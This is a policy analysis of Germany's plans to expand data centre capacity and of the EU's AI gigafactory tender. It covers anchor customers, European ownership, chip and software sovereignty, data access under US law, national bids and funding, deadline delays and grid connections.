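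Mistral would be the most obvious anchor customer for a European gigafactory, but it is arranging its own computing. In February 2026 it announced a $1.2 billion data centre investment in Sweden, and at the end of March it raised hundreds of millions of euros for a site near Paris, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. Hess and Sieker also list a French campus that the neocloud Fluidstack plans to build for Mistral. Its first stage would have 500,000 H100 equivalents, five times the minimum for a large gigafactory, and the campus would have 1 GW of power by 2028.

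This supports both sides to some extent. Mistral, a European AI developer, evidently expects to need computing on a very large scale, so demand exists. But if it builds or rents enough elsewhere, a gigafactory will need other customers. The gigafactory could still get Mistral's overflow, or win its business with a lower price. American cloud companies are another possibility, since the tender allows them as anchor customers.

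Neoclouds are also counting on European demand. Hess and Sieker list a site in Finland where Nebius planned 60,000 H100 equivalents for many customers. In France, Sesterce has announced two sites that would have 500,000 each by 2030. Together they would exceed the minimum of 600,000 for all seven gigafactories combined. If Sesterce builds them and finds customers, the fear of too little demand was exaggerated, but the gigafactories will have a strong competitor. A lack of customers could be one of several reasons for Sesterce not to build them.

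The AI factories are a poor guide to demand from paying customers because they mainly serve research and give small firms free support. interface's *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025) examined 13 of them and found that they suit research on medium-sized models but can't do much for commercial AI across the EU. Companies that have outgrown an AI factory are a possible market for the gigafactories, but they can also go to a neocloud, and many probably will if they need the computing power before 2028.

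The political foundation FES worries that if the state sees creating demand as its job, public bodies may have to adopt AI to support local companies, whether or not they need it. This concern is reasonable for the finished AI services of Layer 3. They get 40 to 50 per cent of the first purchased computing time before anyone knows how many town halls want these services.

FES also argues that taxpayers will bear the risk of outdated chips, because the gigafactories would rely on H100s, which the asset manager Brookfield expects to disappear by 2028. FES misreads the tender, which uses the H100 only as a unit of measurement. If a site's actual chips become outdated, the consortium bears most of the loss. Taxpayers bear some of it, because in phase 1 they could still be paying 2027 prices for the same chips in 2032, when newer ones may be much cheaper to use.

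### When a site should grow

Telekom opened the Munich centre before it had sold all of the capacity. Some customers will sign up for a new kind of service only when they can try it, so a strict rule that customers must come first would prevent many useful projects. Telekom's approach was to build a first stage at its own risk and expand once that was full.

EuroHPC's plan has two phases, and the start of phase 2 depends on the next EU budget rather than on how full the site is. If the money arrives while half of the phase 1 chips are idle, the consortium still has to expand as it promised in its bid. A consortium with a full site and a long waiting list can add chips earlier, but it won't know when or whether the additional public purchases will come.

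EuroHPC could reduce this risk by making the start of phase 2 depend on utilisation as well as the budget. For example, it could require that paying customers fill 60 per cent of the existing chips for six months. The timing of Europe's large sites would then be less certain. Someone who thinks Europe urgently needs more computing would reject this condition, while a bank would probably welcome it.

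## The argument for European ownership and technology

A data centre in Germany may do little for Europe's independence if an American company owns it, supplies its chips or has to hand over its data to an American court. A third group of critics therefore cares less about how many megawatts Germany adds than about who controls the data centres.

The German government shares much of this concern. In the strategy, it warns that hostile actors could use their control of networks and computing systems to put economic pressure on Germany, and it wants to reduce dependence on powerful non-European suppliers "from software to chip". But the strategy's targets count a Microsoft data hall the same as one owned by Deutsche Telekom, so Germany could double its capacity by 2030 while becoming more dependent on foreign companies.

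Ownership, technology and law are separate problems, as a few typical cases show.

| Example | Who runs it | Whose AI chips | Can a US court demand customers' data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hyperscaler's site in Frankfurt | American company | mostly American | yes |
| Telekom's AI centre in Munich | German company | American | less easily |
| Hyperscaler's rented part of a gigafactory | EU-led consortium and the hyperscaler | probably American | yes |

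The harm would also develop at different speeds. If the US government ordered a cloud company to stop serving a German customer, the customer could lose access the same day. If it banned chip exports, the installed chips would keep working, and the shortage would build over several years. A court order for data might cause no visible disruption, and the customer might never learn of it.

### What European AI companies asked for

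The European AI Forum, an umbrella group for more than 3,000 AI companies, argued for strict rules almost five months before the tender opened. Its German member is the KI Bundesverband. In its letter of 2 March to EuroHPC's Governing Board and the Commission, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), the forum supports the gigafactories but fears that Europe could spend billions strengthening the companies it wants to depend on less.

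The Forum wanted EuroHPC to check every bid for "structural dependencies" on non-European hyperscalers and to exclude consortia in which such companies hold a dominant or controlling position. It also wanted EuroHPC to reserve computing capacity for European users, with priority for start-ups, smaller firms and research institutes. Other users would need prior approval and would have to show that their use served European interests.

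The amended EuroHPC regulation already restricts or excludes companies from outside the participating states if their involvement is contrary to the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. The regulation does not specify when that is the case, and the Forum wanted a strict reading.

The Forum's members would benefit from this, since many need computing time and some presumably compete with the hyperscalers, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. More awkwardly, the Forum also asked for looser funding rules because it feared that too few countries could commit money in time. Excluding foreign companies makes the shortage of money worse, unless European investors or governments fill the gap.

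### Who owns and runs the site

EuroHPC JU adopted part of the Forum's first demand in its tender specifications. Each bidder must name a coordinator that is established in the EU and controlled by EU entities or citizens. The coordinator must lead the project and have real power over technical, financial and operational decisions.

EuroHPC defines control as the ability to exercise decisive influence. A majority stake counts, as do veto rights, power over board appointments, and commercial or financial ties that give an owner such influence. EuroHPC also considers the combined influence of non-EU owners. An American fund that owns 20 per cent of a coordinator and can veto its budget could therefore disqualify the coordinator, while a fund with 40 per cent and no special rights might not.

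This test applies to the coordinator, which need not be the company that owns the site. If bidders set up a joint company owned 60 per cent by an American investor and 40 per cent by a German operator, the joint company would fail the test. The coordinator rule alone wouldn't exclude the bid, though, because the German operator could be the coordinator instead. It would still have to show that it was in charge, which would be hard if the American investor could outvote it.

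Other consortium members can come from well outside Europe. In slides from June, EuroHPC JU listed as eligible the EU, its associated countries, all members of the OECD (mostly rich countries), and countries with certain partnership agreements. One of these agreements is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains. The EU and Germany have both joined it, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026). The slides were preliminary, but Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) reported in October that companies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and India could take part, and attributed this openness to the need for capital.

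EuroHPC is stricter about daily operations. Staff of the coordinator or the hosting entity, the company that operates the site, must do the critical work inside the EU. This covers system administration, maintenance and data handling, so an American partner couldn't run the machines from the United States. A public body made up of the Commission and the national authorities that help pay for the site must also approve any substantial change of ownership, so an American company couldn't take over a European winner after the award without that body's consent.

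The weakest point is the rule on anchor customers. Hyperscalers can take this role and run their part of the site independently, and the general sovereignty conditions may not apply to them or to the services they sell. An American company could rent 60 per cent of a gigafactory while the public buyers used 10 per cent. It would not need to join the consortium, so even the Forum's proposed ban might not cover it. EuroHPC could still object if the contract were large enough to give the customer control over the coordinator.

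EuroHPC insisted on screening all end users, including those of a hyperscaler. The Forum wanted foreign users to have to prove that they serve European interests, but this isn't required. Agreements with non-EU users need the public body's approval only if they might raise concerns about the EU's security, interests or autonomy.

The German government goes further than EuroHPC in wanting a German private data centre operator to lead the consortium for a German gigafactory. For all other data centres, it welcomes investors from outside the EU, although it says it mainly wants to strengthen German and European companies, especially small ones. The strategy sets no maximum share for foreign owners and no minimum for European ones, so its preference for European ownership has little effect on most of the planned capacity.

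### Whose chips and software the site uses

Neither plan comes close to independence in chips. The German government admits that existing and planned AI centres in Germany rely on non-European hardware, and that European semiconductors can hardly compete with near-monopolies. It wants at least some of the gigafactories' chips to come from a European designer, but gives no percentage.

EuroHPC encourages, but does not require, bidders to consider European hardware by phase 2, if they judge it mature and competitive enough. The European part of the plan therefore falls mainly in phase 2, for which the EU has not yet secured the money. A site that never gets beyond phase 1 could run entirely on American chips without breaking any rule.

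The timetable for software is firmer. EuroHPC expects each site to have a European-controlled software stack, meaning the programs that manage the machines and let customers build AI models on them, no later than the fourth year after it opens. For a site that opens at the end of 2028, that means by the end of 2032. Public buyers pay for phase 1 over five years, so they might use mainly American software for four of them. EuroHPC acknowledges that hyperscalers and other specialised cloud companies can help a site open sooner and become profitable, particularly in phase 1.

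Even then, a European stack would depend on the chipmaker's own software. Nvidia, for example, supplies the drivers for its chips and CUDA, the programming system that many AI tools rely on. A consortium that keeps the chips can replace the cloud software, but it can't easily replace the chipmaker's software.

### The letters of intent and the EU–US trade deal

EuroHPC encourages European chips, but the Commission has also sought American ones. It signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give gigafactory consortia "seamless access" to hardware, according to the Commission's launch text on the website of CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. The text presents the letters as a follow-up to the 2025 EU–US trade deal.

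Export Compliance Daily's *EU to Buy AI Chips, LNG Under Trade Deal With US* (2025) reports that when Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the EU's trade deal with the United States, she said American chips would power the gigafactories and help the United States keep its technological lead. Bermingham's *EU to curb AI chip flows to China* (2025) reports that the joint statement that followed in August 2025 included $40 billion of American AI chips, along with security standards to stop technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

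The gigafactories alone could not use $40 billion (about €35 billion) of chips. For the EU to spend its full €5 billion, the seven together would have to buy about €29.4 billion of computing equipment, and some of that would be storage, networking and cooling. But companies building ordinary data centres in Europe will also buy American chips, so the EU can probably reach the figure without steering the gigafactories towards American chips. The deal doesn't rule out European chips, but it fits poorly with a policy of buying fewer American ones.

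A letter of intent is useful to a bidder, since chips are scarce and a consortium without a delivery date can't promise to open within 18 months. But such letters usually don't bind the seller to a quantity or price, and one from Nvidia would offer little protection if the US government restricted exports. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to 17 EU countries, though not to Germany. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

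American conditions can also apply after the chips are installed. In its June slides, EuroHPC said that operators with American chips would have to comply with any US restrictions on how a gigafactory uses them, and couldn't transfer them elsewhere without EuroHPC's consent. Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories* says that the letters concern supply, while the EU's sovereignty conditions govern the infrastructure and data after installation. This describes the documents fairly, but the two issues aren't separate if Washington can decide which customers may use the installed chips.

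### What European chipmakers can deliver

Europe is strong in some of the technology around AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German government says that German and European companies offer important solutions for energy efficiency, the use of waste heat and cybersecurity. But the government found no competitive European design or production of key components such as processor cores and memory. Even the JUPITER supercomputer gets its AI performance from Nvidia chips.

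The closest European products serve other purposes. The French company SiPearl designed the Rhea1 chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. Rhea1 is a general-purpose processor for supercomputers that can work alongside AI accelerators but not replace them. The Dutch company Axelera AI makes chips for running finished models, known as inference, in cameras and small servers. In March 2025, EuroHPC awarded it up to €61.6 million to develop a larger inference chip for data centres. Inference is a more realistic market for European chipmakers to enter than training because it needs less elaborate connections between chips.

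So a gigafactory that had to use only European accelerators could not open on the EU's timetable. A small quota for phase 2 would not necessarily cause the same delay. Suppose a site with the Lot 1 minimum of 75,000 H100 equivalents had to get 10 per cent of its computing from European chips, and a European company could by then offer a chip that matched the 2022 H100 in speed and power use.

| For 7,500 H100 equivalents | Number of chips | Power for the chips |
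|---|---|---|
| AMD MI455X | about 1,100 | 2.8 MW |
| Hypothetical European chip | 7,500 | 5.3 MW |

The European chips would need almost twice as much electricity, but the extra 2.5 MW is small for a 120 MW site. They would probably also cost more, which would worsen the bid's price score. Still, an order for 7,500 chips could be very valuable to a young company, and a similar quota at all seven sites would mean orders for at least 60,000. The larger obstacles are that this chip doesn't exist yet and that customers would have to adapt their software to it.

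This is the best case for using the gigafactories as industrial policy. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* mentions the hope that they will stimulate European chip design, but the present rules don't require bidders to contribute to that. Germany also supports European AI chip development through a joint European project on advanced semiconductors, and the Commission gave AI chips more weight in its June proposal for a revised Chips Act. Neither will provide chips in time for a site that has to open in 2028.

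### Whose courts can demand the data

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or another valid legal order can make a company under US jurisdiction hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Frankfurt. The company can challenge the order in court, but not solely on the ground that the data is stored abroad.

A European owner reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Deutsche Telekom, for instance, controls T-Mobile US, so American authorities have some leverage over the group even if it keeps all its German customers' data in Munich. The outcome of a case would depend on which company controls the data and how far an American court thinks its power extends. A customer can also encrypt data so that the operator can't read it. This works well for storage, but the machine usually has to decrypt the data to compute with it.

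In the strategy, the German government names foreign law as a weakness of the hyperscalers. It also notes that their European competitors can't always match them in range and scale, and that customers find it hard to switch. Its remedies mostly concern the state's own data. The government wants authorities to use vetted and preferably European cloud services, and is preparing a tender for a sovereign cloud platform for AI. Private companies can still choose an American provider.

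EuroHPC is stricter about the core of a gigafactory. Operational data, including logs and other technical records, must stay in the EU and under the jurisdiction of a member state. The operator must also protect the site from unauthorised access under non-EU laws. But one important passage bars only "ineligible" third countries from access to data. The United States appears to be eligible, since its companies can take part, so it is unclear whether that passage covers American courts. Other passages probably do cover them, because they refer to non-EU laws in general.

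These rules protect a German machine builder that rents computing directly from the consortium. Because of the exception for anchor customers, they may not protect one that rents chips in the same European gigafactory from an American hyperscaler.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

Germany left much of its sovereignty policy to the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, which was not yet law. Three of the strategy's 12 technology measures depend at least partly on the act. The government wanted it to define sovereign cloud services across Europe, make it easier for public bodies to buy European ones, and set binding rules and incentives for European content in data centres.

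The Commission proposed the Act on 3 June 2026. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), it is meant to give the EU more computing power and make it less reliant on foreign companies for cloud and AI services. The Commission has apparently become more cautious about capacity. In March, *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* (Virkkunen, 2026) said that the Act would aim to triple the EU's data centre capacity by 2030. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), the proposal allows five to seven years for this. That would move the target date to between 2031 and 2033.

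Public purchasing is the main tool against dependence. Under the proposal described in Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, member states would assess how much damage foreign control could do to a public service and assign it one of four levels of protection. Cloud companies would use a self-assessment or an independent audit to show which level they meet. Public bodies could buy only services that meet the minimum level for the task. According to BILL, a website that tracks legislation, they would also have to consider the "EU added value" of cloud and AI services.

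A town's public events calendar would presumably need little protection, but a system that controls hospital records might need a provider beyond the reach of foreign courts. The Act could therefore bring the gigafactories customers if public bodies had to move sensitive work to European providers and the gigafactories met the required level.

Critics disagree about how strict the proposal is. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) claims that the CLOUD Act prevents any American provider from legally meeting its standards. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report with Zuzanna Warso of Open Future, Irion expects it to preserve the status quo. They object that the Commission treats dependence as an information security problem, and that a legal test based on preserving public order leaves too many public activities outside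 the stricter rules.

Both could be partly right. The top level may well exclude American companies, but this changes little if member states assign only a few services to it. The number of contracts at each level will matter more than how the top level is worded.

The Act was still a proposal on 18 November 2026, when Parliament's researchers last updated their briefing. A week earlier, Parliament had presented a report on it, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Parliament and the member states in the Council must both agree on the text, and EU laws of this kind often take well over a year. The German government wanted to start all its measures by March 2027, and although it can lobby for the Act by then, it is unlikely to be able to apply it.

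As proposed, the Act would give Germany most of what it wanted on cloud definitions and public purchasing. The purchasing rules would do less for Germany's third aim, European content in data centres, because private companies building for private customers would not have to follow them.

### Whether strict rules would slow the build-out

Opponents of strict rules argue that Europe must choose between more computing soon and more European computing later. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, Peters calls the Act discriminatory and warns that it could split the market. Peters writes for CCIA, a technology industry association with an obvious interest in the matter, since its members include Amazon and Google. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* raises the more practical concern that public institutions could end up with certified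 providers that can't handle serious AI work.

The worry is justified for chips, since a European-only rule would stop the gigafactories. For customers, whether it is justified depends on how much a site needs a hyperscaler's business. With the illustrative costs used earlier, a site breaks even at 50 per cent utilisation. Public purchases would fill about 10 per cent of a minimum-size Lot 1 site, so the consortium would have to sell another 40 per cent to break even. If a hyperscaler committed to 30 per cent in advance, the consortium would have only 10 per cent left to sell, and a bank would be much more willing to lend.

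But the share rented by the hyperscaler would add little to European independence, because the hyperscaler's customers would face much the same supplier and legal risks as in any other American cloud. The consortium would also depend heavily on one buyer, which could demand a lower price or leave when its contract ended. Limiting the share that any one non-European customer can rent would reduce this risk but make the first years harder to finance.

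It is also late to change the rules, since Lot 2 bids were due on 3 December 2026 and Lot 1 bids are due in February 2027. When EuroHPC JU changed only a deadline in November, bidders in both lots had to create and submit their bids again. New ownership rules would require companies to renegotiate their consortia as well. EuroHPC could more easily apply strict standards when judging bids and approving later changes of ownership.

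For Germany as a whole, the risk of delay is smaller than either side suggests, because the tender's rules apply only to gigafactories. A 150 MW site would be 5 per cent of the 2,980 MW that Germany wants to add by 2030. Even very strict rules for that site would not slow down the other 95 per cent or make it more European.

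## Whether German and EU efforts support or obstruct each other

Most of the German strategy does not depend on the EU's gigafactory plans. The one exception is the German government's promise to support a gigafactory bid and buy computing time if the bid wins. This promise is also the main source of federal money for new private AI capacity, so the EU's rules and delays largely determine when and how Germany can spend that money.

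### Germany's billion euros

In early August 2026, about a week after the tender opened, the federal research ministry said Germany had raised its commitment by about €200 million to €1 billion, according to the news report *Bund stockt KI-Gigafactory-Förderung auf eine Milliarde Euro auf* (2026).

Germany's new figure of €1 billion equals the most that the host of a large (Lot 2) gigafactory would have to contribute. The host has to match EU funding of up to €200 million in phase 1 and up to €800 million in phase 2. Germany's earlier €800 million would have been €200 million short of that maximum. A Lot 1 site needs at most €500 million from its host, so the increase would have served little purpose there unless the government hoped for two such sites.

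This makes Lot 2 the likely target of the German money but doesn't prove it. EuroHPC JU left the annex on national commitments blank in the specifications of 28 July and promised to complete it for the opening. Open Future describes the completed version, Annex 2, as a list of what each state has pledged, so readers can check there which lot the German money covers.

Germany may pay much less than €1 billion. If a site's computing equipment cost €3 billion, the 17 per cent limit would reduce the EU's share to €510 million, and Germany would only have to match that. Phase 1 would cost Germany at most €200 million, spread over five years from when the site opens, or €40 million a year.

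€200 million would buy the German state rather little computing. At the average price of €2.90 an hour used earlier for Lot 2, it pays for about 1,600 H100 equivalents running continuously for five years, compared with around 24,000 in JUPITER. The promise is therefore worth making mainly if it persuades investors to build the rest of the site.

Germany can't easily spend all of the remaining €800 million it has promised until all 27 member states agree on the next EU budget. If that budget contained only half of the planned phase 2 money, a Lot 2 site might get €400 million from the EU, and Germany would have to match only that amount. It could still spend the other €400 million on additional computing time, but state aid rules would apply to that spending.

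In other respects the plans fit together well. In March, the German government promised to buy computing time. EuroHPC's guidance still allowed for grants as well at that point, but EuroHPC later chose purchases. The same guidance let each state decide how to use its share of the time. Germany also wants a cloud platform on which public authorities can run AI, and 40 to 50 per cent of the first purchased time is for finished AI services, which suit those users. The gigafactory could supply the platform, but if different ministries plan the two separately, Germany could pay twice for similar services.

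### What the German government may not do

Germany has to compete for a gigafactory site. The first round in 2025 drew 76 or 77 proposals, depending on the report, and ITPro lists possible sites in ten countries: Germany, Italy, France, Poland, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Portugal and Spain. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, all ten and eight other countries have since signed the joint purchasing agreement. EuroHPC JU said it expected the gigafactories to be in at least seven member states. With at most seven winners, a country is therefore unlikely to win twice, and at least three of the ten would not get a main site.

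The German government insists on getting one, as the headline of *Bundesregierung pocht auf Zuschlag für KI-Superrechenzentren* (2026) puts it. But it can do little to make this happen apart from offering money and improving general conditions for builders. Under EuroHPC JU's guidance, a state may consult the whole market but may not discuss the content of a future bid with a particular consortium. It has to honour its commitment wherever in the country the winning site is. It also can't restrict the money to purely national projects without raising doubts about its neutrality. (EuroHPC wrote this guidance before the tender, whose documents take precedence if they differ.)

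These rules conflict with parts of the German strategy. The government wants a German private operator to lead the consortium and AI capacity to be spread across the country, and it is developing a concept for preferred building areas. It can't make its €1 billion conditional on any of these aims. Regional money has a similar problem. For example, Bavaria could contribute to the national commitment, but the federal government would still have to pay if the winning site were in Brandenburg.

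If a French-led consortium won with a cross-border bid that put the main site in France and a small second site in Germany, the German government would have to match the EU's purchases there. The government presumably didn't intend this, but the strategy doesn't rule it out.

Germany has less influence under the joint route with the EU, but it will probably avoid a separate state aid procedure. This is a reasonable exchange as long as the joint route isn't much slower.

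### The German bidders

German companies originally discussed a joint bid. This "Deutschland AG" failed, partly because SAP and Siemens showed little interest, according to a report by the news agency dpa in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität*. By 30 July 2026, several groups were preparing to compete separately:

- Deutsche Telekom
- Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of the retail group behind Lidl and Kaufland
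- the cloud company Ionos, together with the construction company Hochtief
- smaller companies, including Impossible Cloud from Hamburg and Blue Swan from Bavaria

This list may be out of date. Telekom was still considering a site in Bavaria in November, although it disliked the terms. EuroHPC JU treats bids as confidential and will not announce anything about the awards until it has written to the bidders, so a company could drop out without the public knowing.

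Separate bids aren't necessarily bad for Germany. If three German bids each had an independent 40 per cent chance of winning, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.6³ = 78%

A joint bid would need a 78 per cent chance of success to match the three separate bids, assuming those were independent. But they wouldn't be, because the bidders would face similar electricity prices and approach the same customers. If one bid failed because German industry wouldn't commit to buying computing time, the others would probably fail too.

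The rivalry also weakens each bid. Open Future notes that bidders must show customer interest, for example through letters of intent or advance contracts. A carmaker can give every German bidder a letter of intent, but it will sign a large binding contract with only one. EuroHPC's scoring also favours large sites, and companies that pool their capital can promise more chips.

German bidders may also be competing for the same public money. If Germany limits its commitment to one site, only the best German bid can win. Without such a limit, €1 billion would cover the first phase of several German sites, but not the full expansion of all of them.

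Losing bids also use up resources. Five German projects of 120 to 150 MW each would need land and power for 600 to 750 MW, although most of them can't win. Some of the losers will presumably build ordinary data centres on their sites instead. Others may give up after keeping the land from someone who would have used it.

### How the deadlines moved

When the German government published its strategy in March 2026, it expected the EU to support at most five gigafactories and choose them that summer. At the end of the summer, companies were still writing their bids.

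| Date | What changed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2026 | EuroHPC opens the tender for up to seven sites, with bids due on 12 November | none needed |
| 22 October 2026 (press report) | deadline moves to 3 December | reportedly a lack of bids |
| 5 November 2026 | Lot 1 moves to 4 February 2027, Lot 2 stays at 3 December | member states need time for their budgets |
| 30 November 2026 (press report) | Lot 2 moves to 30 December | bidders need more time |

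El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports the last change, citing unnamed sources who spoke to the news agency Europa Press. EuroHPC's tender page, which was open on 24 November, still gave the date as 3 December. As of early December, the new date comes only from a press report and needs checking against that page.

Economía Digital's claim that nobody had bid by October also needs some caution. Even if true, it is weak evidence that companies lacked interest, because the report appeared three weeks before the original deadline. A sensible consortium would still have been negotiating with banks and customers then, and bidders gain nothing by submitting early. EuroHPC JU did not give a lack of bids as a reason in its November notice. It told companies to recreate all "draft and submitted" tenders, which doesn't reveal whether it had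 received any finished ones.

The budget problem was easier to foresee. In March, the European AI Forum warned that the timetable would be difficult for countries that had already adopted their 2026 budgets, and that fewer might take part as a result. EuroHPC's early guidance had offered a partial solution by letting a state without a finished budget make a provisional commitment and confirm it six weeks before bids were due.

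If that rule still applies, it explains why a short extension wouldn't have helped. With bids due on 12 November, states would have had to confirm their funding by 1 October, when many parliaments were still debating their 2027 budgets. The new Lot 1 deadline gives them until 24 December. In its notice, EuroHPC didn't name the countries that needed more time, but Germany could be one of them.

Since the tender opened, Lot 1 has slipped by 12 weeks, and Lot 2 by about seven if the December report is right. The delay before the opening was longer, as EuroHPC had planned to open the tender in February 2026 or later and did so only at the end of July. Stan writes that repeated delays since early 2025 had already frustrated some of the partners the Commission needs.

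A 12-week delay hardly matters for Germany's 2030 target, but the dates can't keep slipping, because the EU's secured €1 billion belongs to the budget that ends in December 2027. EuroHPC presumably has to sign the first contracts before then. A Lot 1 deadline in February leaves less than eleven months for the evaluation, the award and any further problems.

### Spain, Czechia and France

Spain has the kind of broad alliance that Germany failed to form. Its consortium consists of the national government, the government of Catalonia, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho. It is bidding in Lot 2. Lockwood describes it as a Spanish-Portuguese project in Móra la Nova, Catalonia. Portugal could help pay without having a large site of its own, because EuroHPC lets several states share the matching sum. In the tender's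 example, one state pays €120 million and another €80 million.

The Spanish consortium includes a bank, a builder and a telecoms company, whereas in Germany Telekom and Hochtief belong to rival bids. Spain's government has also found a way to be closely involved despite the neutrality rules, because EuroHPC allows public bodies to join a consortium. The government would then be part of the seller while also helping to pay for the purchases, and EuroHPC will have to ensure that this doesn't give the Spanish bid an unfair advantage.

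Relying on a single alliance also leaves only one chance of success, and having a government as a partner brings political risk. El Derecho reports that the conservative PP has won Spain's general election, and a new government could have other priorities.

The Czech bid centres on one company, České Radiokomunikace (CRA). CRA is already building the country's largest data centre near Prague and would expand it into a gigafactory if it won, according to Sedlák in *Sliby vs. realita*. The Czech state has promised to invest, and the French computer maker Bull would supply servers assembled in Pardubice. CRA also has agreements with Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise, which together want to take tens of megawatts.

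CRA appears to be bidding in Lot 1, since Novinky.cz's *Čekání na AI gigafactory se protáhne. Brusel posunul termín* (2026) gives its new deadline as 4 February. The two customers could therefore fill much or all of the first phase if they sign for as much as they say they want. One is German, so some of the demand a German gigafactory needs may go to Prague. The other also belongs to the Spanish consortium, so rival national bids can share partners.

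CRA's Jan Kavalírek, who handles regulation for the project, told Sedlák that another unexpected postponement didn't look very professional and that Europe needed to invest instead of waiting for more paperwork. CRA can at least continue with the data centre it is already building.

France depends less on partners than either of them. Stan reports that France has signalled it will go it alone. This probably means a bid without other countries. It can't mean leaving the EU scheme altogether, because France signed the purchasing agreement. The AION consortium alone aims for almost three times the Lot 2 minimum.

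France also has more alternatives if it doesn't win an EU gigafactory. Fluidstack plans a 1 GW campus for Mistral, with nearly seven times the power of a minimum-size Lot 2 site. Such plans can fail, but they don't depend on EuroHPC's decision. Germany also has private projects, but its government's largest contribution to AI capacity takes effect only if a German bid wins.

### Whether joint buying adds scale or causes waiting

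The argument for joint buying is that the EU's matching money makes Germany's go further. A purely German scheme of the same size would cost the federal government twice as much, and state aid approval would probably take time too. (Germany pays for part of the EU's share through its contributions to the EU budget, so the gain is smaller than a doubling.)

Critics can reply that the countries now wait for one another, and the Lot 1 extension is good evidence for this. A consortium whose government had its money ready still got a new deadline in February because other governments weren't ready with theirs. The consortium may have welcomed the extra time, but it had to keep its investors and suppliers waiting.

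How much this waiting costs depends on the bidder. A Lot 2 site with the phase 1 minimum of 40,000 H100 equivalents, 70 per cent utilisation and an average price of €2.90 an hour would take in:

40,000 × 8,760 hours × 0.7 × €2.90 = about €711 million a year

The EU and Germany together would buy at most €400 million of computing time in phase 1, spread over five years. A company that already had enough customers would give up more revenue by waiting a year than it could receive from all of these purchases. The real loss would be smaller, because revenue isn't profit and a later site would have better chips, but such a company still has a strong reason to start building without EuroHPC.

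The longer the tender takes, the more it will attract companies that need public purchases because they don't have enough customers. This doesn't hold for every company, since CRA has interested customers and still wants to take part. Telekom fits the pattern better, as it had full order books and expanded in Munich without waiting for the tender.

In Munich and Prague, the delays are holding up additional capacity that companies would build only with EU support, while data centres that have their own customers are going ahead. Even a long delay to the tender would therefore leave most of the German plan unaffected.

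Joint buying probably helps Germany get a larger gigafactory, but has almost certainly delayed it. That trade-off looks reasonable if the EU provides the phase 2 money. If it provides only the phase 1 money, Germany will have waited for €200 million, or 4 to 5 per cent of EuroHPC's estimate of a gigafactory's cost.

### Whether a gigafactory would take customers from German sites

Public purchases would fill about 16 per cent of a minimum-size Lot 2 site at full expansion, according to the earlier estimate. In a 150 MW site, that would leave the operator about 126 MW to sell to others, more than six times the power of Telekom's expanded centre in Munich.

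A gigafactory could compete with two kinds of German data centre. The first is a specialised AI cloud like the one in Munich, which rents chips to industrial companies. A nearby gigafactory with the same chips would be an obvious alternative, especially for small firms that could get some of the computing time bought with public money for free.

Colocation operators could also lose out. Open Future, citing the Commission's impact assessment for the Cloud and AI Development Act, writes that these operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because such contracts bring a faster return. Gigafactory operators may seek the same three companies as anchor customers. If one of them rented 50 MW in a gigafactory instead of a planned colocation site in Frankfurt, the gigafactory would be fuller, but the total amount of computing in Germany would not increase.

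Some displacement is therefore likely. If half of the 126 MW went to customers who would otherwise have used other German sites, and those sites were never built as a result, the gigafactory would add only 87 MW to German capacity. Its contribution to the 1,500 MW target would fall from 10 per cent to about 6.

In a fast-growing market, this would mostly be a temporary problem. If Germany were on course for its AI target, it would add almost 500 MW of AI capacity in the last year before 2030. At that rate, customers for 126 MW would amount to about three months of growth, so a private operator that lost some of them could soon find others.

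A half-empty gigafactory would do more harm. In the earlier cost example, an hour of use costs an operator only €0.60 on top of its fixed costs, so an operator with idle chips is better off renting them out at €3 an hour than leaving them unused, even though it needs far more to cover all its costs. Private competitors would have to lower their prices or lose customers. The public purchases don't directly pay for such discounts, but without the purchases the gigafactory might not exist.

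Telekom says it doesn't need a gigafactory, but if Schwarz Digits or Ionos won one, Telekom's Munich data centre would have to compete with it. This may also explain some of the interest in the tender.

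## Whether Germany can supply the power, land and permits by 2030

A gigafactory and the private data centres it would compete with all need a grid connection, a site and several permits before they can open. Electricity supply is less of a problem. The German government expects data centres to use about 10 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2025, roughly 2 per cent of national consumption. Doubling data centre capacity at today's efficiency would add about 4 per cent. Germany's total electricity consumption has also fallen in recent years, as the government told the Left Party in July. But a data centre cannot use spare electricity from elsewhere in the country if its local substation is full.

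### How a data centre gets a grid connection

Four transmission operators run Germany's extra-high-voltage lines, which carry electricity across the country. Distribution operators, often municipal utilities, run the levels below. A large data centre usually connects to the high-voltage grid, and some of the largest connect at the substations where that grid meets the transmission lines. The process is roughly as follows:

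1. The developer finds a site and asks the grid operator for a certain amount of power from a certain date.
2. The operator checks whether the nearby lines and transformers can carry the extra load. A distribution operator may also have to ask the transmission operator above it.
3. If there is room, the operator offers a connection point and reserves the capacity. The developer usually pays a contribution towards the cost of the grid.
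4. The developer builds a substation on the site, and one of the two sides builds the line to it.
5. The operator switches on the connection, and consumption rises as the data centre fills up.

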